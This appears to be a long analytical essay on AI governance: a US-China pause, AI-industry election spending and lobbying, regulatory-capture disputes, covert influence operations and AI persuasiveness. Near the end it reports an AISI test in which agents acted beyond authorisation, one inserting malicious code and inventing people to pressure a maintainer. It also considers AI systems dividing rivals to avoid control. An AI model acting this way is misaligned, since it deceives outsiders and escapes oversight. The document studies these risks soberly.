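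Critics of a ban on superintelligence cite competition with China. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Roussel and colleagues quote, warned that a one-sided halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China". He noted that shortly after the public call for a ban, the head of Alibaba announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion. This is a good objection to pausing alone, but it doesn't show that China would reject a joint pause, and one company's plan is weak evidence of what the Chinese government wants.

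*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that an American race could provoke the rivalry it was meant to win. The paper warns of three dangers in such a race: China might overtake the United States, the two might go to war, or both might lose control of AI. War could start through miscalculation, because governments cannot count AI capability as they count missiles. Both sides might therefore expect to win, or fear that the other was about to gain a decisive lead.

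If they are right about China, the United States may be acting like the worried developer that races only because it wrongly believes its rival is not worried. If they are wrong, a unilateral American pause could put the United States in the position of the leader in the Subversion world, whose caution gives its rival an opportunity. American officials can prepare for both possibilities by offering to pause only if China does too, which would also test what China's leaders believe.

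## Lobbying, election money and regulatory capture

The United States could make China such an offer only if the president and Congress supported it, and people with a lot of money at stake try to influence both. Two political networks with funding from the AI industry spent about $117 million on the 2026 midterm elections, according to figures in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. One wanted light national rules for AI and the other strict ones, and critics accused each of trying to buy the laws it wanted.

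### Kinds of influence

Persuasion means changing people's minds by giving them reasons or evidence. Lobbying means trying to influence officials' decisions on behalf of an interest. Lobbyists often persuade, but they can also bargain, for example by offering to support another bill in return, or manipulate officials by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement. Any of these methods can lead to regulatory capture, an outcome in which a regulated firm or industry shapes regulation for its own benefit.

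Three questions help tell these apart: whether the target knows who is behind the message, whether the claims are true, and whether the influence works through the target's own reasons.

Suppose a developer writes to a senator that a bill would cost every AI start-up $1 million a year. If the figure is right and she changes her vote because she cares about start-ups, the developer has persuaded her. If the developer pays an apparently independent association to send the same letter, she may change her vote for the same reason, but she cannot take the developer's interest into account. If the true cost is $10,000, the developer has deceived her, whoever signed the letter. The developer could also threaten to spend $5 million on her opponent's campaign. The threat may be open and truthful, and it gives her a reason to change her vote, but that reason is her wish to stay in office, which has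 nothing to do with whether the bill is any good.

A company can lobby over the terms of an agreement that it is also a party to. Anthropic, for example, has drafted a safety bill for Congress that it would have to obey. Lawmakers can hardly exclude the companies that know the models best, but they have to expect each one to favour rules that suit it.

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of capture, the economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", because governments can do things for firms that firms cannot do for themselves, such as keeping out new competitors. A few firms gain a lot from such a rule, while millions of customers each lose a little. Suppose a rule earns five firms $100 million a year each and costs 250 million customers $4 each. Society loses a net $500 million a year, but no customer will spend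 a day fighting over $4, and each firm can profitably spend tens of millions defending the rule.

Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s, when railways wanted to hold back road transport. States tended to allow heavier lorries where farmers owned many of them, and where railways carried goods over distances too long for lorries to compete.

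A firm can support a rule and gain from it without having captured the regulator. Seat-belt laws, for example, benefit both seat-belt makers and passengers. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss therefore argue that anyone alleging capture must show that the rule departs from the public interest and that the industry's own efforts caused the departure. They also point out that an industry can capture regulation by keeping it weak, so the charge could apply to investors who want light rules for AI as well as to a developer that wants strict ones.

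### Two networks of election money

Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, was the first big super PAC for the AI industry. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the model for such groups, a cryptocurrency super PAC called Fairshake. Fairshake built a large reserve, punished candidates who opposed the regulations its donors preferred, and spent money to support friendly candidates in both parties.

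A reserve of this kind can influence many more politicians than it could pay to defeat. A group with $50 million can spend $10 million in each of five races. But 100 legislators may each think they have a 5 per cent chance of being targeted, and those who care only mildly about AI may decide to avoid the subject.

Public First Action, a nonprofit that wants stricter rules, set out to weaken that threat. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead the group. Carson promised that no official who backed AI safeguards would "stand alone", according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*.

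| | Leading the Future | Public First Action |
|---|---|---|
| Best-known donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna; the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and Ron Conway | Anthropic; Amodei and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave to an affiliated super PAC |
| Affiliated groups | American Mission (supports Republicans), Think Big (supports Democrats) | Defending Our Values (supports Republicans), Jobs and Democracy (supports Democrats), Public First (supports both) |
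| Sum it says it raised | Over $140 million by spring 2026 | Over $80 million before Anthropic's second gift in July |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |

The fundraising totals are the groups' own claims and may include money that was only pledged. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that when Leading the Future claimed to have raised $125 million, its filings showed about $50 million in donations.

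Although the two networks oppose each other, both promote American AI and cite competition with China. Leading the Future wants one national framework in place of differing state laws, and its leaders say the framework should also protect users' safety. Anthropic accepts that Congress could override some state laws, but only with a federal law at least as strict as Anthropic's own proposals. The networks therefore disagree mainly about how strict a national law should be and how much states could add to it.

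### Who can see where the money comes from

Super PACs must name their donors to the Federal Election Commission, but Public First Action does not have to because it is a 501(c)(4) social welfare organisation. It gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Voters could look up the transfer but could not see who had given the nonprofit the money. Innovation Council Action, a group that David Sacks supports, is also a 501(c)(4). Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reports that the group planned to score lawmakers on their support for President Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to support or oppose.

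In February 2026 Anthropic publicly gave Public First Action $20 million but barred the group from using it to influence federal elections. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) and reports in many other outlets presented the donation as money for the election campaign. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action corrected the reports until Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. In the meantime, politicians and other donors had reason to think that Public First Action could match its opponents.

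Nobody has shown that Anthropic stated anything false. But many people had a mistaken impression that helped the group Anthropic supported, and Anthropic could have corrected it in a sentence. When it gave another $20 million in July, Anthropic (2026) announced that neither gift could help elect any candidate.

The restriction also matters less than it seems to, because Anthropic's money can make more campaign advertisements possible without paying for any of them. A 501(c)(4) cannot have election campaigning as its main activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that campaigning must stay below half of its spending. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it can therefore spend almost $40 million from other donors on elections.

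### The contest over Alex Bores

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member and the main author of the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law. He ran for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, which is so strongly Democratic that the winner of the Democratic primary is almost certain to win the seat.

Leading the Future promised to spend millions to keep Bores out of Congress, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Think Big's advertisements attacked him partly for his former job at Palantir, a software company that works for US immigration enforcement, although Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale was among Leading the Future's backers. Bores said he had left Palantir because of that work. Democratic voters had their own reasons to care about immigration enforcement, so the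 advertisements appealed at least partly to their judgement. But the donors opposed Bores because of his AI law, and viewers would not have learned that from the name "Think Big" at the end.

Bores lost the primary in June to another Democrat, Micah Lasher. According to NDTV Profit, Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores, while Public First spent $15 million on his behalf. Those figures do not fit well with the claim by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, that the technology industry's money "buried" him. Sledge's analysis of federal records puts the two networks' combined spending on the race slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which was 42 per cent of everything they spent on primaries.

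Bores lost the nomination to Lasher even though more money was spent on his side. The attacks may still have hurt him, since $8 million is a lot for one congressional district and a second $8 million probably has less effect than the first. Lasher also had the support of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman he had once worked for, and it is impossible to tell from one race how much the attacks and Nadler's support each contributed to the result.

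Leading the Future's victory later hurt it. The contest mobilised supporters of AI safety, and after the race Brockman, under pressure from OpenAI's staff, dropped his second gift of $25 million. In October Conway, the only Democrat among its named donors, said he would not give again. The lesson for other legislators was mixed, because an author of an AI law had lost his race but had attracted nearly twice as much money as his opponents spent to defeat him.

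### The November results

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November. According to NDTV Profit, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future supported won (85 per cent), with two races still undecided. Ten of the 17 candidates Public First supported won (59 per cent).

These rates mostly reflect which candidates the groups chose. If 40 of the 48 candidates had been in safe seats with a 97 per cent chance of winning, and the other eight had even chances, about 43 would have been expected to win without any help. Leading the Future favoured safe seats. Shortly before the election, Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Public First's lower rate is just as hard to interpret, because a group that backs candidates in difficult races will lose more of them.

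The largest late bet was on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. American Mission and another committee close to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Graham, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost. That is hard to reconcile with 41 winners out of 48 unless the two counts cover different races.

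*Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) combines the spending of the AI and cryptocurrency industries. Their side lost nine of the 12 competitive races decided by the morning after the election, having spent $74.7 million on those nine and $28.3 million on the three it won. The cryptocurrency group Fairshake alone spent $166 million in the election, so these losses are better evidence about cryptocurrency's money than about AI's. It was also a bad year for Republicans everywhere. Measuring the money's effect would require knowing how the same candidates would have done without it. The South Carolina result shows only that a few million dollars could not save a candidate against a strong national swing.

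The results don't show clear support for pacing either. Two thirds of voters said in NBC's exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says opposition to data centres helped decide important races. But a voter who dislikes a data centre because of its electricity use may have no opinion about loss of control. Still, legislators who want to regulate frontier developers now have less reason to fear the industry's money. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who both wrote state AI laws, won seats with Public First's help.

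The candidates Leading the Future backed did not always support its positions either. It spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the election for governor of Florida and then supported state AI rules that its donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails".

But opponents of a law need fewer allies than its supporters do. A bill has to pass both houses, and the president can veto it. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to end debate, so 41 senators can block them. Jesse Hunt, the spokesman for Leading the Future, reminded supporters of regulation about this after the election. A network that wants Congress to override state laws faces the same difficulty, because states can keep passing their own laws unless Congress passes one to stop them.

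### The charge of capture against Anthropic

In October 2025, long before the election, David Sacks wrote that Anthropic had a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He did not deny that AI might escape human control or destroy many jobs, but thought Anthropic was exaggerating both dangers without evidence. In August 2026 he criticised a proposed industry self-regulator as a "DMV for AI". DMVs are the American offices that issue driving licences, and they are notorious for their queues. Sacks expected models to wait so long for approval that China would win.

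A queue would also delay Anthropic's own models, so it would be regulatory capture only if it hurt smaller competitors more. Sacks made that argument about a draft safety bill by Anthropic that was circulating in Congress in October. He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces his post). He objected to a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

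A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal points. The threshold refers to the total number of FLOP used to train a model. A common estimate is six times the number of weights in the model times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights and 17 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^25 FLOP. If a chip averages 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 10,000 chips could do this in 29 days. At $2 per chip per hour, this would cost about $14 million.

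Leading models take about 10^27 FLOP to train, 100 times the proposed 10^25 threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. On the same assumptions, training one would cost about $1.4 billion. Sacks is therefore right that 10^25 is far below the frontier. A well-funded start-up can already afford a 10^25-FLOP training run, and more start-ups will be able to as chips improve. A law that used this threshold alone would in time cover many companies that are nowhere near the frontier.

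Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, would regulate a developer only if it trained models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up with a model above the compute threshold, $50 million in revenue and a research budget of $200 million would be exempt. Sacks's warning about most of Silicon Valley was therefore right if the October bill dropped the financial test, but wrong for now if the bill kept it.

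In *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, Anthropic had earlier invited start-ups to suggest thresholds and given annual revenue of about $100 million as an example. The newer figure is five times as high. A company that wanted to burden small competitors would have had no reason to raise the threshold.

Companies above the threshold would have to publish a safety framework, report on their risks at least every six months, engage an independent evaluator and protect their models against theft. They would also have to tell the government about serious incidents within 15 days. Much of this work costs about the same regardless of a company's revenue. If these fixed costs came to $20 million a year, they would take 4 per cent of revenue at a company with $500 million and 0.04 per cent at one with $50 billion. The burden relative to revenue would therefore be heaviest for companies that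 had just crossed the threshold, and these could become Anthropic's next serious competitors. Congress could reduce the problem by phasing in the duties as revenue grows.

The underlying question is whether the compute threshold should depend on how much compute the best models use or on how much a dangerous model needs. Sacks compares 10^25 with today's best models, which suggests raising the threshold as they grow. Anthropic expects that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall as methods improve, which is an argument for keeping the threshold low or replacing it with a test of what a model can do. If training a model that gives real help in making a biological weapon took 10^26 FLOP this year but only 10^25 in two years, a threshold that had risen with the best models would miss it. Anthropic proposes that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year. The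 European Union's AI Act already presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, while California's law starts at 10^26 and reserves its strictest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million.

Sacks also disputes METR's independence. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an article in The American Conservative, points to METR's funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. Such ties are a good reason not to rely on a single evaluator. Anthropic's framework suggests that a government agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, so that no company could choose a friendly evaluator.

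thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes and disputes a statement in which Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered critics of the bill. Cimino said the company drafted the text because policymakers wanted to see what its ideas would look like as a bill. He agreed that parts could be improved and said Anthropic would, for example, make clearer that states could still set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.

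thezvi objects that the draft would override state laws without the very strong federal standard that Anthropic had always demanded in return. This criticism fits Stigler's theory better than the one about the threshold does. Every large developer, Anthropic included, would save money if one mild federal law replaced several strict state laws. It would be a case of capture if Congress passed the weaker standard because of the companies' lobbying. But the bill was still only a draft, Anthropic had promised to change it, and it had supported several of the state laws in question. Amodei says it helped to pass those in California, New York and Illinois, all of which bind Anthropic itself.

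### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI used a lawsuit to investigate whether its rival Elon Musk was funding its critics. Musk was suing to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company, a change that several nonprofits also opposed. OpenAI's lawyers suspected that Musk might be behind these groups and sent them subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or testify. NBC News counted at least seven organisations that received subpoenas, including Encode, Ekō, the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute.

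That October, Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena to his home while he and his wife were having dinner. The subpoena also covered his private messages about SB 53, the California transparency law that Encode had campaigned for. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode, and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, later said that the subpoena had made it impossible for his small group to get insurance.

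OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had itself entered the case by filing a brief on Musk's side, and that this raised fair questions about who was funding Encode. The dispute also divided OpenAI, whose head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

Asking who funds a campaign is reasonable, and Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. But messages about a state law would reveal far more about an opponent's political strategy than about Musk's money. Responding to a subpoena also requires time and legal fees even if the suspicion is false, a burden OpenAI could bear far more easily than a nonprofit with a handful of staff.

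A general disclosure rule would be fairer than having companies investigate their own critics. It could require any group that spends more than a set amount on elections or lobbying to name its large donors, whichever side it is on. Under such a rule, voters would have known who was paying for Public First Action and Innovation Council Action. But people who give to unpopular causes may face retaliation if they are named, a risk the US Supreme Court recognised in 1958 when it ruled that Alabama could not force the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to reveal its members. A high threshold would protect small donors while still exposing anyone who paid for most of a campaign.

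Despite the suspicion, OpenAI endorsed the employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* nine months after Calvin's complaint, and Encode also supported it.

### What an interested motive proves

Each side attributes the other's claims to self-interest. Sacks says Anthropic exaggerates the danger to win favourable rules, and supporters of regulation say investors play it down to protect their profits. Both may be right about the motives, but those motives do not affect how great the danger is.

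People's motives affect how much one can learn from the fact that they make a claim. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a certain model could help make a biological weapon. A disinterested tester would report this danger 90 per cent of the time if it were real and 10 per cent if it were not, so the tester's report should raise the listener's estimate to 50 per cent. A company that profits from alarm might report the danger 95 per cent of the time if it were real and 80 per cent if it were not, so its report should raise the estimate only to about 12 per cent.

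The listener learns little from the company's warning but has no reason to lower their estimate of the danger below 10 per cent. Lowering it would make sense only if the company were more likely to report the danger when it was not real than when it was. Someone who thinks Anthropic would issue the same warnings whether or not the danger was real should therefore ignore the warnings and look for other evidence.

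Statements are more informative when the speaker gives something up to make them, as Coxon did when he resigned. Anthropic's support for state laws that bind it is weaker evidence, because those laws also bind its main competitors.

Other claims can be checked without trusting the people who make them. The records of the attack on Hugging Face show what OpenAI's agents did, whatever OpenAI or METR might gain from describing it. Sacks also has an interest, since his venture capital firm invests in technology start-ups that would benefit from lighter rules, but that doesn't make his claim about the compute threshold any less likely to be true. Anyone with the text of the bill can check whether it exempts the start-ups.

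## Covert influence by states and by AI systems

Someone who only wants an agreement to fail has an easier task than a lobbyist trying to win officials over to a client's position. Two developers that would slow down if they trusted each other will race if that trust weakens, even if neither changes its mind about how dangerous AI is. An outsider who secretly undermines their trust, under a false name or with false evidence, is manipulating them.

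### Dividing a group without persuading it

Forged evidence of bad faith can work even when its target doubts it. In the earlier example of a race, the less worried developer should pause only if it sees more than a 62.5 per cent chance that its rival will pause too. Suppose it puts the chance at 75 per cent, then receives an apparently leaked memo in which the rival's managers plan to go on training in secret. The developer suspects a forgery, but thinks such a memo is twice as likely to appear if the rival plans to cheat as if it doesn't. Its estimate that the rival will pause therefore falls from 75 to 60 per cent (from odds of 3:1 to 3:2), and it races.

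An outsider can also discredit a mediator, such as an independent evaluator. Suppose a government with the same threshold sees a 50 per cent chance that the other side is keeping an agreement, and the evaluator then reports no violations. If such a report is four times as likely when the other side is complying as when it is not, the government's estimate rises to 80 per cent. If rumours about the evaluator's competence, even ones that don't mention the other side, make the government treat the report as only one and a half times as likely, the estimate rises only to 60 per cent.

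A covert actor that amplifies both sides of a dispute makes each side think the other is larger and more extreme than it is. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake social media accounts, used one Facebook page to call a protest at an Islamic centre in Houston and another to call a counter-protest there on the same day. In the AI dispute, a covert actor could pose both as campaigners who want to jail AI researchers and as investors who mock every safety measure. Moderates on each side would then see less point in negotiating.

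### The campaign against the neutron bomb

Such campaigns were hard to measure long before AI. In 1977 the United States was considering whether to produce neutron bombs, small nuclear weapons that kill mainly through radiation, for use against Soviet tanks in Europe. The Soviet Union campaigned against them through its own media, foreign communist parties and peace organisations that it funded. In April 1978 President Carter postponed production. János Berecz, a senior official of Hungary's ruling communist party, later counted the campaign among the most successful since the Second World War.

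Berecz had a reason to claim success. Carter also had other reasons to hesitate. He was uneasy about the weapon himself, and West Germany did not want to be the only country in continental Europe to accept it. Many opponents acted independently of Moscow. Egon Bahr, a leading member of West Germany's governing Social Democrats, called the bomb a perversion of human thinking soon after the American press revealed the plan. Soviet money probably amplified existing opposition, but nobody can say whether Carter would have decided differently without it.

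### Operations aimed at the AI debate

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes the best-documented recent cases. OpenAI had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to people in China. The operators of one campaign, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", seem to have worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. They asked ChatGPT in Chinese for English comments and comic strips about data centres raising household electricity bills. Fake accounts on X then posted these next to links to genuine news reports. The operators also had ChatGPT edit their work reports, one of which discussed how to build believable everyday personas on Facebook and keep spare accounts in case the platform closed some.

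The second operation, "Tech and Tariffs", produced cartoons attacking US tariffs and the US pursuit of technological dominance. The operators asked for pictures of President Trump but none of China's leader, Xi Jinping. Accounts that appeared to belong to the same network posed as ChatGPT users and falsely claimed that their data had been compromised. OpenAI compares this with a Chinese campaign in 2022 against Lynas, an Australian company that planned to process rare earths in Texas and so reduce dependence on China.

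Neither operation spread far. OpenAI rated the activity as Category One, the lowest of six levels on a scale of how widely influence operations spread, because it stayed on one platform and there was no sign that other people took it up. Most posts drew little or no response. Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at OpenAI, told reporters, "This was not a case of an influence operation creating a debate", according to HNGN's *China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to inflame U.S. tech debates, OpenAI says* (2026). The Chinese embassy in Washington said it did not know the research and rejected what it called groundless attacks. OpenAI needs data centres and was itself a target, so it might be tempted to exaggerate the threat, which makes its finding that the posts had almost no reach more credible.

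In late August, X announced that it had found some 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, about 200 of which (0.1%) had posted about AI and energy, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* notes that X's sample posts used illustrations from OpenAI's June report, so the announcement may not describe a new operation.

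A Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in October was far more successful, though it did not concern AI policy. The operators of "Dark Clark" ran a fake think tank, the Social Research Center, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. They hired local researchers who apparently did not know whom they were working for. They also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. OpenAI put the operation in Category Five because it had probably prompted politicians in several countries to comment publicly. Even so, the operators overstated their success, which shows why an operation's internal reports are poor evidence of its effect. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed*, they asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for without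 having been involved.

Someone could use the same methods against an AI agreement by setting up a fake institute that publishes honest research for a year and then releases a forged document about an evaluator. There is no public evidence that anyone has tried this, and nobody has shown that a covert operation changed a decision about AI safety.

The search for such operations has large gaps, however. OpenAI can see only what people do with its own models, so it cannot detect an operator who runs an open-weight model on their own computers. The US government has also cut back its efforts, disbanding the FBI's task force on foreign influence in 2025. American intelligence agencies still reported Russian, Iranian and Chinese attempts to sway voters before the 2026 midterms, according to CBS News' *Top intel Democrats say they've "war-gamed" how to react*. The lawmakers who described these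 assessments did not mention AI policy.

### Mistaking critics for foreign agents

American officials have made much larger claims about foreign influence on the opposition to data centres than this evidence supports. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, called the opposition a "Chinese psyop" (psychological operation). In May the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, blamed "foreign-sourced dark money" for some of it, as Brumfiel (2026) reports in *The theory taking the rich by storm*.

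It was reasonable to have some suspicion that China was influencing American opposition to data centres. China would gain if the United States built fewer, and polls cited by Masley (2026) in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* show that American voters went from an even split on having a data centre nearby to 71 per cent against within nine months. But a survey in August 2026 found that 61 per cent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area. Applied to all adults, that is about 160 million people, or 800 for every account in X's whole bot farm. The opponents also come from both parties, and Republicans lead 55 per cent of the opposition, according to Collins (2026) in *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop*.

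In a September letter, two Republican committee chairmen in the House made the more serious allegation that the network of Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman who lives in Shanghai, moved $278 million into American advocacy groups. They asked the Treasury and the tax authority to investigate groups linked to him. RedState's *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026) summarises the letter. It also cites a report by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank, that connects a small socialist party to ten local moratoria, a permanent ban and four cancelled projects, with nearly $24 billion of planned investment at stake.

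Popular Information's *Republicans insist data center opponents are victims of a “Chinese psyop”* checked the think tank's report. The socialist party does not disclose its donors, so outsiders don't know whether Singham is one of them. The party had campaigned in 11 of the more than 500 places that restricted data centres, and even there the restrictions might have passed without it. The report's author, who once worked for a company that runs data centres, concedes that much of the opposition is "indisputably authentic".

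The report also objects to an event at which Senator Bernie Sanders hosted two Chinese professors, Yi Zeng and Xue Lan, to discuss slowing AI down. It describes the professors as tied to the Chinese government. Both are well-known AI experts who appeared on a public panel with American and Canadian academics. If Americans treat such conversations as foreign influence, they will find it much harder to learn what an agreement with China could contain. A foreign state that wanted to prevent an agreement would benefit from that suspicion without spending anything.

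Agreement with a foreign government is weak evidence that a person works for it. Payment, instructions or a false identity would be better evidence. Investigators who prove that one group took foreign money have learned nothing about other people who make the same claims.

### How well AI systems persuade

AI could make covert influence cheaper and more effective. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared how persuasive AI systems and skilled people were in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political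 topic.

The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. The debaters, for example, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They also chose the issues, and all of them had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The table shows how many points each group moved opinion, compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved it.

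| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI system that beat them and had seen what it would have written in their place. Their row includes only data from the experiment they took part in, so it is not exactly comparable with the others. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to a professional fundraiser gave about 7 pence more, and those who had talked to an AI system gave 21 pence more.

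The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the experimenters held the AI systems to the debaters' length and speed, the systems did no better than the coached debaters, and their checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which partners had made things up.

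When the researchers contacted the participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, whereas a negotiator has instructions, colleagues who check claims, and years of knowledge. AI's lead was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, against 7.0 among those who knew less), so it might shrink further with experts, but nobody has tested that. The experimenters had told the AI systems to persuade, so the results show what someone could do with such a system but not what it would do on its own.

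### An agent that used false identities

In a test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), AI agents acted against real people and organisations without being told to. AISI ran the agents on a cybersecurity exercise 122 times in late July 2026. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions, which occurred in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, then invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

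AISI said this was the first time it had seen an agent show autonomy and deception so clearly in the real world without being specifically prompted to. But AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the developers' filters against cyber misuse were off. In some runs, a faulty instruction also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI does not know how often agents would behave this way elsewhere, or whether the agent always understood that it was dealing with real people.

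The agent was still pursuing its assigned task, as OpenAI's agents were when they attacked Hugging Face. It appeared to treat the maintainer only as an obstacle. An agent assigned to get a favourable agreement for its owner might treat a negotiator the same way.

### Could AI systems play rivals against each other?

Some people fear that a capable AI system would go further and turn developers or states against each other to keep them from controlling it. The argument needs all of these premises:

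| Premise | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems can change people's minds | Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments | Supported for strangers in text chats |
| AI systems sometimes deceive people without instructions to do so | AISI's test | Supported, but by few cases under unusual conditions |
| Decision-makers on both sides rely on AI advice, or AI systems can reach them | AISI's agent contacted outsiders | Plausible, with little evidence about negotiators |
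| A system has a lasting aim that an agreement would obstruct | Known cases involve aims within an assigned task | Conjecture |
| The system sees that division would serve its aim, and causes it without being caught | None | Conjecture |
| The rivals would have cooperated if it had not interfered | None | Conjecture |

Two people could accept everything in the first three rows but disagree about the three conjectures. If one gives each conjecture a 20 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, and the other gives each 60 per cent, the first puts the whole argument at 0.8 per cent and the second at 21.6 per cent. No experiment so far could settle this 27-fold difference. New evidence about whether systems keep aims of their own from one task to the next would help most.

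A system with such an aim might not want a race. A race would give developers less time to examine it, but would also speed up the development of rival systems with different aims, which could displace it. It might do better by encouraging both sides to trust it, and an agreement that gave it a role in monitoring could suit it very well. Whichever outcome a system might prefer, this is a reason to keep AI systems from controlling what each side knows about the other.

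Two simpler versions do not assume that the system has aims of its own. In the first, a person or state orders the system to divide the rivals, or a developer biases the advice its model gives. Hackenburg and colleagues consider such bias possible even if everyone has equal access to the best models. In the second, nobody intends harm. Chatbots tend to tell users what they want to hear, so if a suspicious delegation on each side asked its own assistant whether the other was cheating, the assistant might confirm its suspicions. Neither version has been observed in a negotiation, but both rely on abilities that AI systems already have.

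### Defences

Provenance checks establish where a message came from before anyone argues about its contents. They helped expose an Iranian operation that placed nearly 100 articles in real news outlets under the names of seven invented journalists. One of them claimed to be an American freelance writer, but Instagram's information on his account showed that it was based in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). A similar check on Dark Clark's researchers would have found real people doing original work. To expose that kind of front, investigators must find out who funds and directs it.

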